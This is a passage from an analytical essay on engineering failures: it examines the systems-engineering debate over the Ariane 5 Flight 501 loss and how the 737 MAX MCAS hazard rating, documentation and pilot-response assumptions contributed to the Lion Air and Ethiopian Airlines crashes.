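The fifth step looks the hardest. The SRI supplier's reviewers did not have the flight profile in their specification. The prime contractor's reviewers could have obtained it, but Garlington points out that their company had taken part in the decision to leave it out. However, he may underrate how much a precondition could have helped. A precondition requiring BH to stay below a stated number would give a reviewer a reason to ask for the trajectory, and nothing in the actual code did so.

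His argument that the method was unnecessary is stronger. An integrated test would have exposed the fault without any change to the code, and engineers can record assumptions in comments or justification documents in any language. The official findings support his point about the test and contradict the software consultant Tom DeMarco, who wrote in a letter supporting the article that "almost no other defense would have been likely to catch" the problem.

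Jézéquel later replied that the article had been "much less ambitious" than its critic supposed, and was meant to draw attention to contracts for reused components. Garlington (1997), in *Rebuttal to Ariane paper*, quotes him conceding that design by contract alone is neither sufficient nor necessary. That concession reduces the original claim to a sensible recommendation about where to write assumptions down.

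#### A failure of systems engineering

Le Lann argues that the fault arose before anyone wrote software. Systems engineers divide a launcher into parts and specify what each part must do and under what conditions. Those conditions include the range of any variable that depends on the launcher's motion, as BH does. He describes the SRI specification as "not erroneous, but incomplete", and says that programmers cannot guess what is missing from it.

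In his later essay, Le Lann accepts that a good software method might, with luck, have led somebody to ask when the alignment function should run or how fast the rocket would move sideways. He thinks it much less likely that anyone would have asked how the processors fail, or whether both SRIs could fail together. The launcher's engineers already knew the answers to the first two questions, so he sees no reason to rely on a programmer to ask them. In *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a research group at Bielefeld University calls his argument "compelling" and adds that its own causal graph of the accident supports him.

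His diagnosis fits the missing trajectory data better than the others do. He seems to be wrong that BH went to the main computer and determined the nozzle commands, since the Inquiry Board describes BH as an internal result of the alignment function. This barely affects his argument, because BH depended on the rocket's velocity either way.

A bigger difficulty is that Le Lann presents the missing range as something the engineers overlooked. The partners had considered whether BH could overflow, agreed on a wrong answer, and separately agreed to leave out the data that would have corrected it. A method that only made them ask the question would not have helped. The method Le Lann wants also demands proof, which would have helped if someone with authority had refused to proceed without it.

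#### A decision that nobody revisited

Nuseibeh himself adds inadequate risk management to the list. The engineers had to choose between robustness and a lower processor load, and they chose the lower load. He thinks this decision was right when they made it but wrong once the requirements had changed, and says that nobody reviewed it as the project evolved.

The second half of this is convincing, but the first is generous, for the same reason as in Jézéquel and Meyer's case. The decision did no harm on Ariane 4, but the engineers had not done the analysis that would justify it. The partners also made at least one new decision about Ariane 5 when they left its trajectory out of the specification, so they had not simply forgotten about it.

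The remedies proposed in this dispute differ in how much someone would have had to know for them to work.

| Remedy | What engineers would have needed |
|---|---|
| Protect all seven variables | Enough processor time |
| Switch off alignment at lift-off | Knowledge that Ariane 5 did not need it in flight |
| Put real SRIs in the system simulations | The planned trajectory, which the simulation team already used |
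| Write a precondition for BH | A reviewer who compares it with the trajectory |
| Review old decisions for the new rocket | Someone who suspects that the trajectory affects BH |

With either of the first two, the flight would have survived or avoided the overflow, even if everyone had still believed that BH had a large margin. The simulation would have shown that this belief was wrong. A precondition or a review works only if a person notices the conflict, and on Ariane 5 the people best placed to notice it had already agreed that there was none. This supports the Inquiry Board's and Garlington's views on what would most reliably have caught the fault, even if Le Lann is right about how it arose.

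### How far "requirements met" is true

The SRI broadly met its specification, but only because the partners had left Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. If the specification had required the unit to work throughout the planned flight, the same hardware and software would not have met it.

The claim that traced requirements were met is too strong for the flight control system as a whole. The simulations were supposed to qualify guidance performance across the whole range of flight conditions and the operation of the redundant sensors. Engineers ran them with models in place of the SRIs, so the results on those two points held for the real units only if the models behaved like them, which they did not on the planned trajectory. Flight 501 therefore combined a false assumption with a requirement marked as met without valid evidence, because nobody had shown that the real SRIs could guide Ariane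 5 along its planned path.

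## How the 737 MAX's automatic trim system was strengthened while its hazard rating stayed the same

Boeing changed the software for the 737 MAX's automatic trim system, MCAS, during development, whereas Ariane 5's guidance software stayed the same while the rocket changed. In 2012, MCAS made a small correction during a high-speed manoeuvre. When the airplane entered service in 2017, MCAS could move the stabilizer about four times as far, and at speeds outside its original design. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS "major" at both dates.

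In KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee reproduces much of Boeing's reasoning about that rating.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX is a modernised version of the 737 Next Generation (NG), with larger engines in redesigned housings. Boeing found through early tests and analysis that the new engines and housings would tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The NTSB says this happens at medium Mach numbers (a Mach number is the airplane's speed divided by the speed of sound).

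Above a certain angle of attack, a wing stalls and loses much of its lift. To get the MAX certified, Boeing had to show that the control column does not become lighter to pull as the airplane approaches a stall. The new engines made this doubtful. After studying several options, Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to the Speed Trim System, which already adjusted the stabilizer when pilots flew by hand.

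According to KNKT, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like the NG for pilots to switch models without simulator training.

When the front edge of the horizontal stabilizer moves up, the tail rises and the nose drops. On the MAX, the stabilizer can move 4.2 degrees from level in that direction and 12.9 degrees in the other. Pilots use it to trim the airplane so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. They control the nose from moment to moment with the elevators, movable surfaces at the back of the stabilizer.

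MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the Mach number, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose. Once the angle had fallen far enough, it moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again.

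On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any electric command that would trim the nose down. MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### Two sensors, one of them in use

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage. Each has a vane that turns to align with the airflow. The airplane has two flight control computers, and each receives the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side. Only one computer runs MCAS on a given flight. The left one runs it on the first flight after the airplane powers up, and the two then alternate.

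MCAS therefore relied on one sensor at a time and did not compare its reading with the other sensor's. If that sensor read much too high, MCAS lowered the nose even when the airplane was nowhere near a stall.

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. It was the airplane's first flight of the day, so the left computer was running MCAS. Mechanics had fitted the left sensor the day before the accident, and KNKT concludes that a repair shop in Florida had most likely miscalibrated it a year earlier.

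### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the 2012 design, a single MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests later showed that the airplane needed larger stabilizer movements near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to raise the limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65 degrees at high ones.

| Flight condition | Authority in 2012 | Authority after March 2016 | Boeing's rating after the change |
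|---|---|---|---|
| High Mach number | 0.6° | 0.65° | Major |
| Low Mach number | Outside the original design | Up to 2.5° | Minor |

Changing the software at this stage was not improper. KNKT notes that an airplane's behavior in a stall is hard to predict by analysis alone, and that engineers often refine control software after flight tests.

But the change was large compared with the stabilizer's range. Starting from the level position, seven full activations at the original limit would have used up the 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. At the new limit, two were enough:

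2 × 2.5° = 5.0° > 4.2°

The new limit also allowed MCAS to run for longer. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it reached the 0.65-degree high-speed limit in about 2.4 seconds and the 2.5-degree low-speed limit in about 9.3 seconds. The longer time is consistent with the flight recorder data, in which the NTSB found first activations of ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine seconds on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. If a pilot took three seconds to react, MCAS would already have finished at high speed, but at low speed it would still have had about two thirds of its movement left.

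### Why the rating stayed "major"

Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, in a full-motion engineering simulator. Engineers commanded the stabilizer to move as it would in an unintended activation, and pilots had to recover. The engineers tested a movement to the 0.6-degree limit and one lasting three seconds. The tests covered level flight and a wind-up turn, in which the pilot steadily tightens a turn so that the angle of attack rises.

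Boeing rated both failures "major" in the normal flight envelope, which covers routine flying. KNKT records a rating of "hazardous" for the wider operational envelope, which includes the wind-up turn. Both accidents happened in ordinary flight shortly after take-off, so the "major" rating is the relevant one.

Boeing re-evaluated the failures after increasing MCAS's authority. KNKT reproduces its argument, which ran roughly as follows:

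1. At low Mach numbers, an unintended activation up to the new limit was "minor", according to an evaluation in the simulator.
2. At high Mach numbers, MCAS's authority and the airplane's aerodynamics had hardly changed, so the rating of "major" from the earlier evaluations still applied.
3. The rating for the whole envelope is the most severe rating in any part of it, so it remained "major".
4. The three-second failure needed no new simulation at low speed. In three seconds the stabilizer would not reach its limit, so this case was milder than the one in step 1.

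Step 3 is a sound rule. If an airplane is in greater danger in one condition than in another, the requirements should follow from the greater danger. Written out, it is

max(minor, major) = major

The argument is valid if the ratings in steps 1 and 2 are right. But the increase to 2.5 degrees affected only step 1, where Boeing rated low-speed activation "minor". Even if that rating was one class too low, correcting it would not have changed the overall rating. The overall rating would have changed only if Boeing had rated low-speed activation at least "hazardous".

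It may seem odd that the larger movement received the milder rating, but there is a physical reason. The force on a tail surface grows roughly with its angle and with the square of the airspeed. In air of the same density, 2.5 degrees produces the same force as 0.65 degrees when the airplane flies at about half the speed, because

√(2.5 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 1.96

So Boeing had some reason to treat high speed as the more dangerous condition. But the comparison is rough and doesn't account for altitude. Air is denser near the ground than at cruising height, so an airplane's tail can still produce strong forces there at a low Mach number. A simulated activation close to stalling speed would not show how a pilot copes with 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement at a higher airspeed soon after take-off.

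The evidence for step 1 is also uncertain because KNKT gives two conflicting versions. In its account of the re-evaluation, it states that Boeing tested the low-speed maximum of 2.5 degrees in the simulator and rated it "minor". In its analysis and findings, it states that Boeing never simulated a movement of that size. The NTSB supports the first version in a footnote, which says that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the motion simulator after the change but doesn't specify which movements they tried.

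The investigators may have meant that no simulation had combined the full movement with its other effects in the cockpit, but their wording doesn't include that qualification. The conflict matters because only step 1 of the argument dealt with the system's new authority. If nobody simulated the low-speed maximum, Boeing's rating of the strengthened system was based on tests of the weaker one.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review raised more general concerns about how consistently Boeing and the FAA had applied the guidance on engineering simulators, including the requirements for showing that a simulator matches the airplane.

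Even an accurate simulation of one 2.5-degree movement would have left out the repeated activations that caused the accidents. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully reverse each movement before the next. The stabilizer would then never move more than 2.5 degrees from its trimmed position. If pilots did not fully reverse the first movement, two activations could use up the whole nose-down range.

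### What a higher rating would have required

Because the rating was "major", Boeing did not have to build a fault tree for unintended activation, and it did not build one. It also did not have to do a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each component could fail and how each failure would affect the airplane.

An engineer using either a failure modes analysis or a fault tree would have found that MCAS relied on a single sensor. In a failure modes analysis, the engineer would ask what happens if the left vane reads too high, and find that MCAS lowers the nose. In a fault tree, the engineer would start from the unwanted nose-down movement and work back to the same vane. KNKT says that a hazardous rating would generally have meant using two sensors, to meet the limit of one failure in ten million flight hours. Boeing could have given MCAS a second input anyway,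 but the "major" rating did not require it.

KNKT may expect slightly too much of the extra analysis. The engineers who designed MCAS presumably knew that it used one sensor at a time, so they would not have needed a fault tree to find that out. They would still have had to judge how serious the effects of a false reading could be, and they could have made the same assumption about the pilots. A higher rating would have helped mainly by setting a stricter limit, which a single sensor would have had difficulty meeting whatever the engineers assumed about the pilots.

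Boeing did analyse false angle-of-attack readings elsewhere, in its assessment of the air data system, which uses the angle of attack to calculate the speeds and altitudes shown in the cockpit. One of the worst cases it considered was the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by a false reading from the other. Boeing judged the effect hazardous until the crew recognised the problem, and calculated that two such independent failures would be more than rare enough to meet the requirement.

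A single false sensor reading could activate MCAS. KNKT argues that Boeing should have included MCAS when it assessed the combined effects of a faulty sensor. In the air data assessment, engineers examined sensor failures but not the nose-down trim that one of them would cause, and in the MCAS assessment they left out the stall warning and conflicting speed readings that would accompany that trim. An auditor could have found each assessment complete within its own scope.

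### Which documents were out of date

In March 2019, a week after the second crash, the *Seattle Times* reported that the safety analysis Boeing had sent to the FAA still listed MCAS's authority as 0.6 degrees. This suggested that Boeing had increased the authority without reassessing the hazard.

The Indonesian investigation supports the newspaper's account of the document but not that implication. KNKT reviewed Boeing's safety analysis for the stabilizer trim system and found that one of its two MCAS hazards was an activation to the "original maximum authority of 0.6°". It also found that Boeing had re-evaluated the hazard assessment after the change and recorded this in a requirements document, but had not updated the stabilizer's system safety assessment (SSA).

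Before the certification flight tests, Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff that MCAS would work at low speed with a new authority of 2.5 degrees, and it gave the FAA an updated description of the flight control system. But the FAA's flight control specialists might have looked for the figure in the stabilizer SSA, and KNKT thinks they may not have known about the change. KNKT blames Boeing for not submitting the required documents and the FAA for not overseeing Boeing well enough.

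The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation described a similar division in a June 2020 timeline of the certification. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they had not known.

An outdated figure could do particular harm because the FAA did not examine everything itself. Since 2009 it had authorised Boeing to appoint people who made many of the compliance findings on the FAA's behalf. According to the FAA's own instructions, heavy workloads limit its staff to reviewing "a small fraction of the whole". Staff therefore use the manufacturer's descriptions and plans to decide where to look more closely. A specialist who read that MCAS could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees had less reason to examine MCAS closely than one who read 2.5 degrees.

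Correcting the figure in the SSA would not necessarily have changed the rating, because Boeing had already reassessed the hazard with the larger figure and kept it at "major". But an FAA specialist who saw the corrected figure could have asked why a movement four times as large was no more serious, and might have learned that the rating depended on an assumption about how pilots would react. The outdated SSA was a traceability fault that made this false assumption harder to find.

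The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated certification documents as MCAS changed, had never assessed MCAS as one complete function, and had reused earlier design assumptions without reviewing them properly. In his covering letter, the panel's chairman wrote that MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication had helped hide the risks of designing software for high-speed turns and then adapting it for low-speed flight.

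The Joint Authorities Technical Review found a similar weakness in the rules for modified airplanes. The FAA issued the first 737's certificate in 1967 and approved the MAX as an amendment to it. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The panel determined that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. It thought the rule worked for separate changes, but not for their cumulative effects or for the way people and systems interact.

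Boeing's re-evaluation of MCAS had the same weakness on a smaller scale. The engineers looked at what had changed since the previous evaluation and found that very little had changed at high speed. This approach is efficient if the previous evaluation was sound, but it gives nobody a reason to re-examine an assumption that both versions share.

The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also investigated the certification over 18 months, using about 600,000 pages of records. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they blame faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They note that Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and argue that if a compliant airplane can crash twice in less than five months, the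 regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed.

The argument depends on the airplane having been compliant, which is uncertain. KNKT found that Boeing had not submitted required documents, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure itself maintains that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. But the staff's conclusion holds whether or not Boeing complied, because either the rules were too weak to prevent the accidents or the FAA certified a noncompliant airplane without noticing.

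### What Boeing told the FAA's training reviewers

A separate FAA group decided how much training pilots needed to move from the NG to the MAX. In discussions that began in March 2016, the month Boeing revised MCAS, the company proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight crew's manual and the tables of differences between the two models.

Boeing argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed, although nobody recorded the reasons in formal minutes. The FAA's final training report, published in July 2017, did not include MCAS in its list of differences. According to KNKT, Boeing and the FAA never discussed the kind of failure that later occurred.

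In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training reviewers about MCAS. In an agreement that postponed the prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the reviewers about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. A Texas jury acquitted one of the two, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, of fraud in a separate trial in March 2022.

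In 2024 the Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the department and Boeing reached a new agreement that required no guilty plea, and that November O'Connor dismissed the charge at the government's request. He wrote that he did not think dismissal was in the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it. Lawyers for the victims' families said they would appeal.

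The charge concerned the training decision, not the hazard rating, so neither Boeing's admission nor the dismissal settles whether the "major" rating was an honest mistake. But the admission raises the possibility that people knowingly withheld information, which the investigations into the rating barely discuss. KNKT describes documents that Boeing failed to update, which can happen through carelessness. According to the admission, employees who knew that a description was out of date let reviewers keep relying on it. Better record-keeping helps prevent careless omissions but does little to stop people from withholding information.

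### An alert that did not work

The MAX also had a more ordinary fault, which involved its "AOA DISAGREE" alert. The alert should appear in front of both pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds in flight. Boeing had fitted it to every new 737 NG since 2006 and carried the requirement over to the MAX as a standard feature.

A subcontractor wrote the display software and linked the alert to a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which airlines could buy as an option. About 20 per cent of airlines had bought it at the time of the Lion Air crash. The alert could not appear on the other airlines' airplanes, however much the readings differed. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the MAX entered service.

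The requirement for the AOA DISAGREE alert was right, but the product did not meet it. An engineer could have found the fault by feeding a display without the optional angle-of-attack indicator two readings 10 degrees apart for 10 seconds and checking whether the message appeared. A display with the indicator would have passed the same test.

Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing AOA DISAGREE alert did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for a software update in the third quarter of 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing review board confirmed the safety decision, but the company moved the update forward. Boeing considered the alert supplementary because pilots can fly safely using speed, altitude and attitude, and the alert's procedure called for no further action.

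This defence is reasonable for pilots, but mechanics could also have used the alert. On the flight before the accident, a different crew flew the same airplane with the same false reading and landed safely. They reported disagreements in speed and altitude, and the maintenance procedures for those faults required only a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors. An AOA DISAGREE message would have required mechanics to check the angles. KNKT thinks that the crew would most likely have reported the message if it had appeared, and that the check would have revealed the 21-degree error before the airplane flew again.

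## What the 737 MAX assessment assumed about pilots

Boeing's "major" rating for unintended MCAS activation depended on the assumption that pilots would correct the nose-down movement within seconds. Boeing based this assumption on FAA regulations and guidance.

### Four assumptions and the rules behind them

Boeing told the NTSB that it had used these assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS hazards in the simulator:

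1. Pilots readily recognise a control input that they did not command, and can counteract it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
2. Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to reduce the force on the control column, by re-trimming or by changing the airplane's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they learned by heart in training.

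Boeing used the same four assumptions when it assessed flight controls on all its models. They were consistent with two FAA regulations on control systems, sections 25.671 and 25.672. Section 25.672 requires the design to let pilots initially counteract the failure of an automatic system without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by overriding it with the controls. A manufacturer can check this by measuring how hard pilots have to pull.

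The third assumption comes almost word for word from the FAA's guide to certification flight tests, AC 25-7C, where it helps to define a short-term control force. FAA regulations permit a stronger pull for a short time than for a long one. In the guide, the FAA counts the force needed to regain control after a failure as short-term because it assumes the pilot will take "immediate action" to trim it away. This assumption is a reasonable way to decide which force limit applies in a flight test, but in a hazard assessment it becomes a prediction of what every airline crew will do.

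The original wording of the fourth assumption, that trained procedures "shall be followed", is odd because engineers normally use "shall" for requirements. Boeing could set requirements for its own design but not for the pilots of Lion Air or Ethiopian Airlines, so here the word could express only an expectation.

In a 2019 presentation to investigators, Boeing gave three more specific reasons for the "major" rating. First, pilots would recognise unintended trim because the trim wheel in the cockpit would turn, the flight path would change or the column would feel heavier. Second, they could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. Third, they would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, move two cutout switches that disconnect the electric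 trim motor, and then trim by hand with the wheel.

The word "continuous" is a weak point in the third reason, because MCAS worked in bursts with pauses between them. A pilot who expected the trim wheel to keep turning during a runaway might not have recognised a runaway that stopped by itself.

These assumptions were also hard for anyone outside the design team to find. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing recorded them in internal coordination sheets, separately from its requirements database. The review saw no obvious way for engineers to check that the assumptions stayed valid as the design developed. The FAA received only a summary of the functional hazard assessment (FHA), without the coordination sheets. An auditor could therefore have followed the links from the hazard to the requirements and tests without reading what Boeing had assumed about pilots.

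The panel found that Boeing's case for keeping some older rules also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced 737 NG pilots. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots started directly on it, including the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's design instructions required engineers to consider eliminating a hazard, or protecting against it through design features or warnings, before relying on pilots. For MCAS, Boeing made pilot action the main protection before considering those options.

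### A simulator test without the alarms

Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabilizer directly. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. KNKT reports that the engineers let the stabilizer move to the limit of MCAS's authority and beyond before the pilots acted. The pilots could still recover with the elevators alone. They also had electric trim and the cutout switches, but did not need the switches.

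Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to an MCAS activation regardless of its cause. One test can cover every cause if they all look the same to the pilots, but a false angle-of-attack reading does more than activate MCAS. It also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the airplane is about to stall, and corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers "IAS DISAGREE" and "ALT DISAGREE" messages.

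All of this happened on both flights that crashed and on the flight before the Lion Air accident, the three flights for which investigators had recorder data. The stick shaker started around lift-off, but MCAS activated only after the crew had retracted the flaps. By the time the trim wheel turned, the pilots were already dealing with a stall warning and contradictory instruments. The simulator tests included none of these effects.

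The tests therefore provided evidence about the first of these probabilities, while the safety of the airplane depended on the second:

P(timely response | trim moves)

P(timely response | trim moves, stick shaker is on, speeds and altitudes disagree)

The second is probably lower. Sumwalt (2019), then NTSB chairman, told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX* that the pilots had been uncertain how to prioritise the alerts and respond to them. Pilots also learn to lower the nose when the stick shaker warns of a stall, so a crew that believed the warning might not immediately have seen a nose-down movement as a fault.

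A stick shaker activating soon after take-off was a plausible scenario. KNKT lists 27 stick-shaker events on 737s in Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018, only one of them on a MAX. Section 25.1309 of the FAA regulations also required the safety analysis to consider the warnings the crew receives, the action they need to take and their ability to detect the fault.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing reused assumptions from earlier airplanes, including how crews respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. On an earlier 737, that reading could set off alarms but not MCAS. Boeing had not fully assessed the pilots' workload with MCAS added. As with Ariane 5, engineers reused an assumption after the system around it had changed.

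### Where the four seconds came from

For test flights, the FAA often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would in that time move

0.27 × (1 + 3) ≈ 1.1 degrees

The Joint Authorities Technical Review says the MAX assessment assumed that a pilot could easily overcome the stabilizer movement that occurred before the pilot responded. With the assumed response time, that movement was less than half of the full 2.5 degrees possible at low speed, so the assessment left out more than half of the movement that could occur.

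Reversing the movement also took longer than making it. With the flaps up, the pilots' own switches moved the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees per second:

| If the pilot starts trimming after | MCAS has moved the stabilizer by | Time needed to trim back |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1.1° | about 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2.5° | about 12 seconds |

Boeing's third assumption excluded the case in which a pilot lets each activation finish and then holds the switch for five seconds. This recovers 1 degree, so each cycle leaves the stabilizer 1.5 degrees further nose-down. If the stabilizer started level, the third activation would take it to the end of its 4.2-degree nose-down range.

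Little evidence supported the four-second assumption. In one circular, the FAA tells test pilots not to begin recovery until three seconds after they recognise a malfunction. The delay makes the test harder for a pilot who already knows which failure is coming and what to do. The three seconds are a minimum delay, but manufacturers seem to use them as if airline pilots would respond correctly within that time. Manufacturers also have to justify their assumed recognition time only if it is shorter than one second, so they can assume one second without showing that it is long enough.

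The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported either figure. It traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. In several FAA studies that contradict it, some general aviation pilots took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. These studies are weak evidence about airline crews, who train more and fly in pairs. A 2013 NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams is more relevant because its subjects were active airline pilots. The panel reports that these pilots also took substantially longer than the FAA's figures, even when they expected the event.

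According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to respond in an MCAS test scenario, and the result was "catastrophic". A single slow response does not establish a typical time, but test pilots should be among the quickest to recognise a fault, so Boeing had reason to ask how an airline crew would do with a stick shaker running.

The difficulty of predicting human responses was also known before Boeing first assessed the MCAS hazards in 2012. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint FAA and industry study which found that existing methods of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory" and called for better ways to determine and validate how people respond to failures.

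The same three seconds also limited what Boeing had to demonstrate in a separate certification test. Section 25.255 requires an airplane to remain controllable after its trim has moved for three seconds at its normal rate. Boeing used the rate of the pilots' switches, 0.2 degrees per second, so the test moved the stabilizer 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer would have moved about 0.8 degrees. A complete MCAS activation at low speed moved it at least three times that far.

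### Three crews and their responses

Because pilots could interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, the length of its first movement shows how long they waited before using them.

| Flight | First MCAS movement | First response with the trim switches | Cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | 10 seconds | After the movement | Used after three movements | Landed safely |
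| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | 10 seconds | After the movement | Not used | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | 9 seconds | About 3 seconds after the movement | Used after the second movement | Crashed |

None of the three crews used the trim switches within the assumed response time of four seconds, or even before the first movement had finished. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain began trimming about 12 seconds after the movement started. The pilots may have pulled back on the column much sooner, so the first assumption may have held even though the third failed. But pulling back on the column does not stop MCAS or move the stabilizer back.

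#### The crew that recovered

Lion Air flight 043 took off from Denpasar for Jakarta with three pilots in the cockpit, including an off-duty first officer in the spare seat. Before departure, the captain discussed the airplane's recent instrument faults with an engineer and knew that mechanics had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor.

When the stick shaker started, the captain held the nose at 15 degrees and kept take-off thrust. He found that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer. While the captain was reaching for the checklists, the third pilot noticed the airplane was descending. The first officer said the control column was heavy, and the captain told him to re-trim as necessary.

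After three automatic movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided this was a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches. A few minutes later he turned the electric trim back on, and the problem returned almost at once. He switched it off again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The stick shaker was active for about 96 minutes in all.

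This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's fourth assumption, since the captain recognised the runaway and used the right procedure without having heard of MCAS. But he was slow to do so. KNKT puts his first urgency call to air traffic control at 14:25:46, and the flight recorder shows that the automatic trim stopped at 14:28:08, almost two and a half minutes later. Until then, the crew kept control by repeatedly trimming back.

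#### Lion Air flight 610

The next morning, a different crew took off in the same airplane. After the first two activations, they extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from activating. They retracted the flaps almost two minutes later, and MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

The captain countered each MCAS movement and kept control of the altitude. Shortly before the crash, he handed the airplane to the first officer without explaining that he had needed to keep trimming nose-up. The trim was then at 5.4 units (one unit is a degree of stabilizer movement). MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved it to 3.4. The first officer trimmed it back only to 3.6 and did not trim enough to counter the activations that followed.

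The force on the column rose to 103 pounds while the airplane descended, so even this pull was not enough to hold the altitude. In certification tests of normal control, the limits for pitch are:

- 75 pounds for a short time with two hands
- 50 pounds for a short time with one hand
- 10 pounds for a long time

The first officer's pull was thus about 37 per cent above the highest limit. The comparison is imperfect because these limits apply to prescribed tests rather than to every emergency. FAA regulations allow up to 125 pounds in one test of recovery from excessive speed with the airplane out of trim. A pilot may be able to pull with 103 pounds of force for a moment, but needing to do so is hard to reconcile with the assumption that counteracting the failure takes no exceptional strength.

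That second assumption depended on the third. Simulator tests had shown that a pilot could counter one MCAS activation without exceptional strength, but several activations did require it if the pilot trimmed back too little after each one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if the FAA had reviewed MCAS's unusual use of the stabilizer more closely, it would probably have found that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

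#### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

By March 2019 pilots had more information. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. In it, the FAA told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian Airlines captain countered only part of the first MCAS movement and all of the second, so part of the first remained. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and moved them, which was the central step of the procedure in the directive.

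However, the airplane was still out of trim when the crew used the cutout switches. The switches disconnect both the pilots' electric trim and the automatic trim, so the crew could move the stabilizer only by turning the wheel by hand. KNKT, summarising Ethiopia's preliminary findings, says the crew confirmed that manual trim was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric nose-up movements, which suggests that someone had restored the electric trim. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the nose went down.

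According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the wheel takes more force to turn at higher speeds and when the stabilizer is further out of trim. The MAX training syllabus covered a runaway stabilizer but not the effect of speed on the wheel. Boeing's engineering simulator could not have revealed the problem, because its wheel did not reproduce these forces.

This crew did much of what the fourth assumption required, but the procedure still depended on the third assumption, that pilots would trim the airplane. Pilots who trimmed fully before using the cutout switches could hold the airplane easily and make small corrections with the trim wheel, but those who used the switches first might be unable to turn it. The panel recommended that the FAA check whether the written procedure emphasized returning to trim enough.

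### The case against the airlines and crews

KNKT attributes the Lion Air accident to MCAS and other factors, and several of its findings concern people outside Boeing and the FAA.

Some of these findings are about maintenance. The engineer who installed the left sensor in Denpasar said that it had passed its installation test, but he had not recorded the measured angles, which his company required. The photographs he later offered as evidence were of a different airplane. When the NTSB and Boeing repeated the test with a sensor deliberately set 33 degrees wrong, the test detected the error, so a correctly performed test should also have caught the 21-degree error on the accident airplane.

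The captain of flight 043 did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the use of the cutout switches in his maintenance log entry. The pilots of flight 610 therefore did not know that another crew had faced the same failure the evening before, or how that crew had stopped it.

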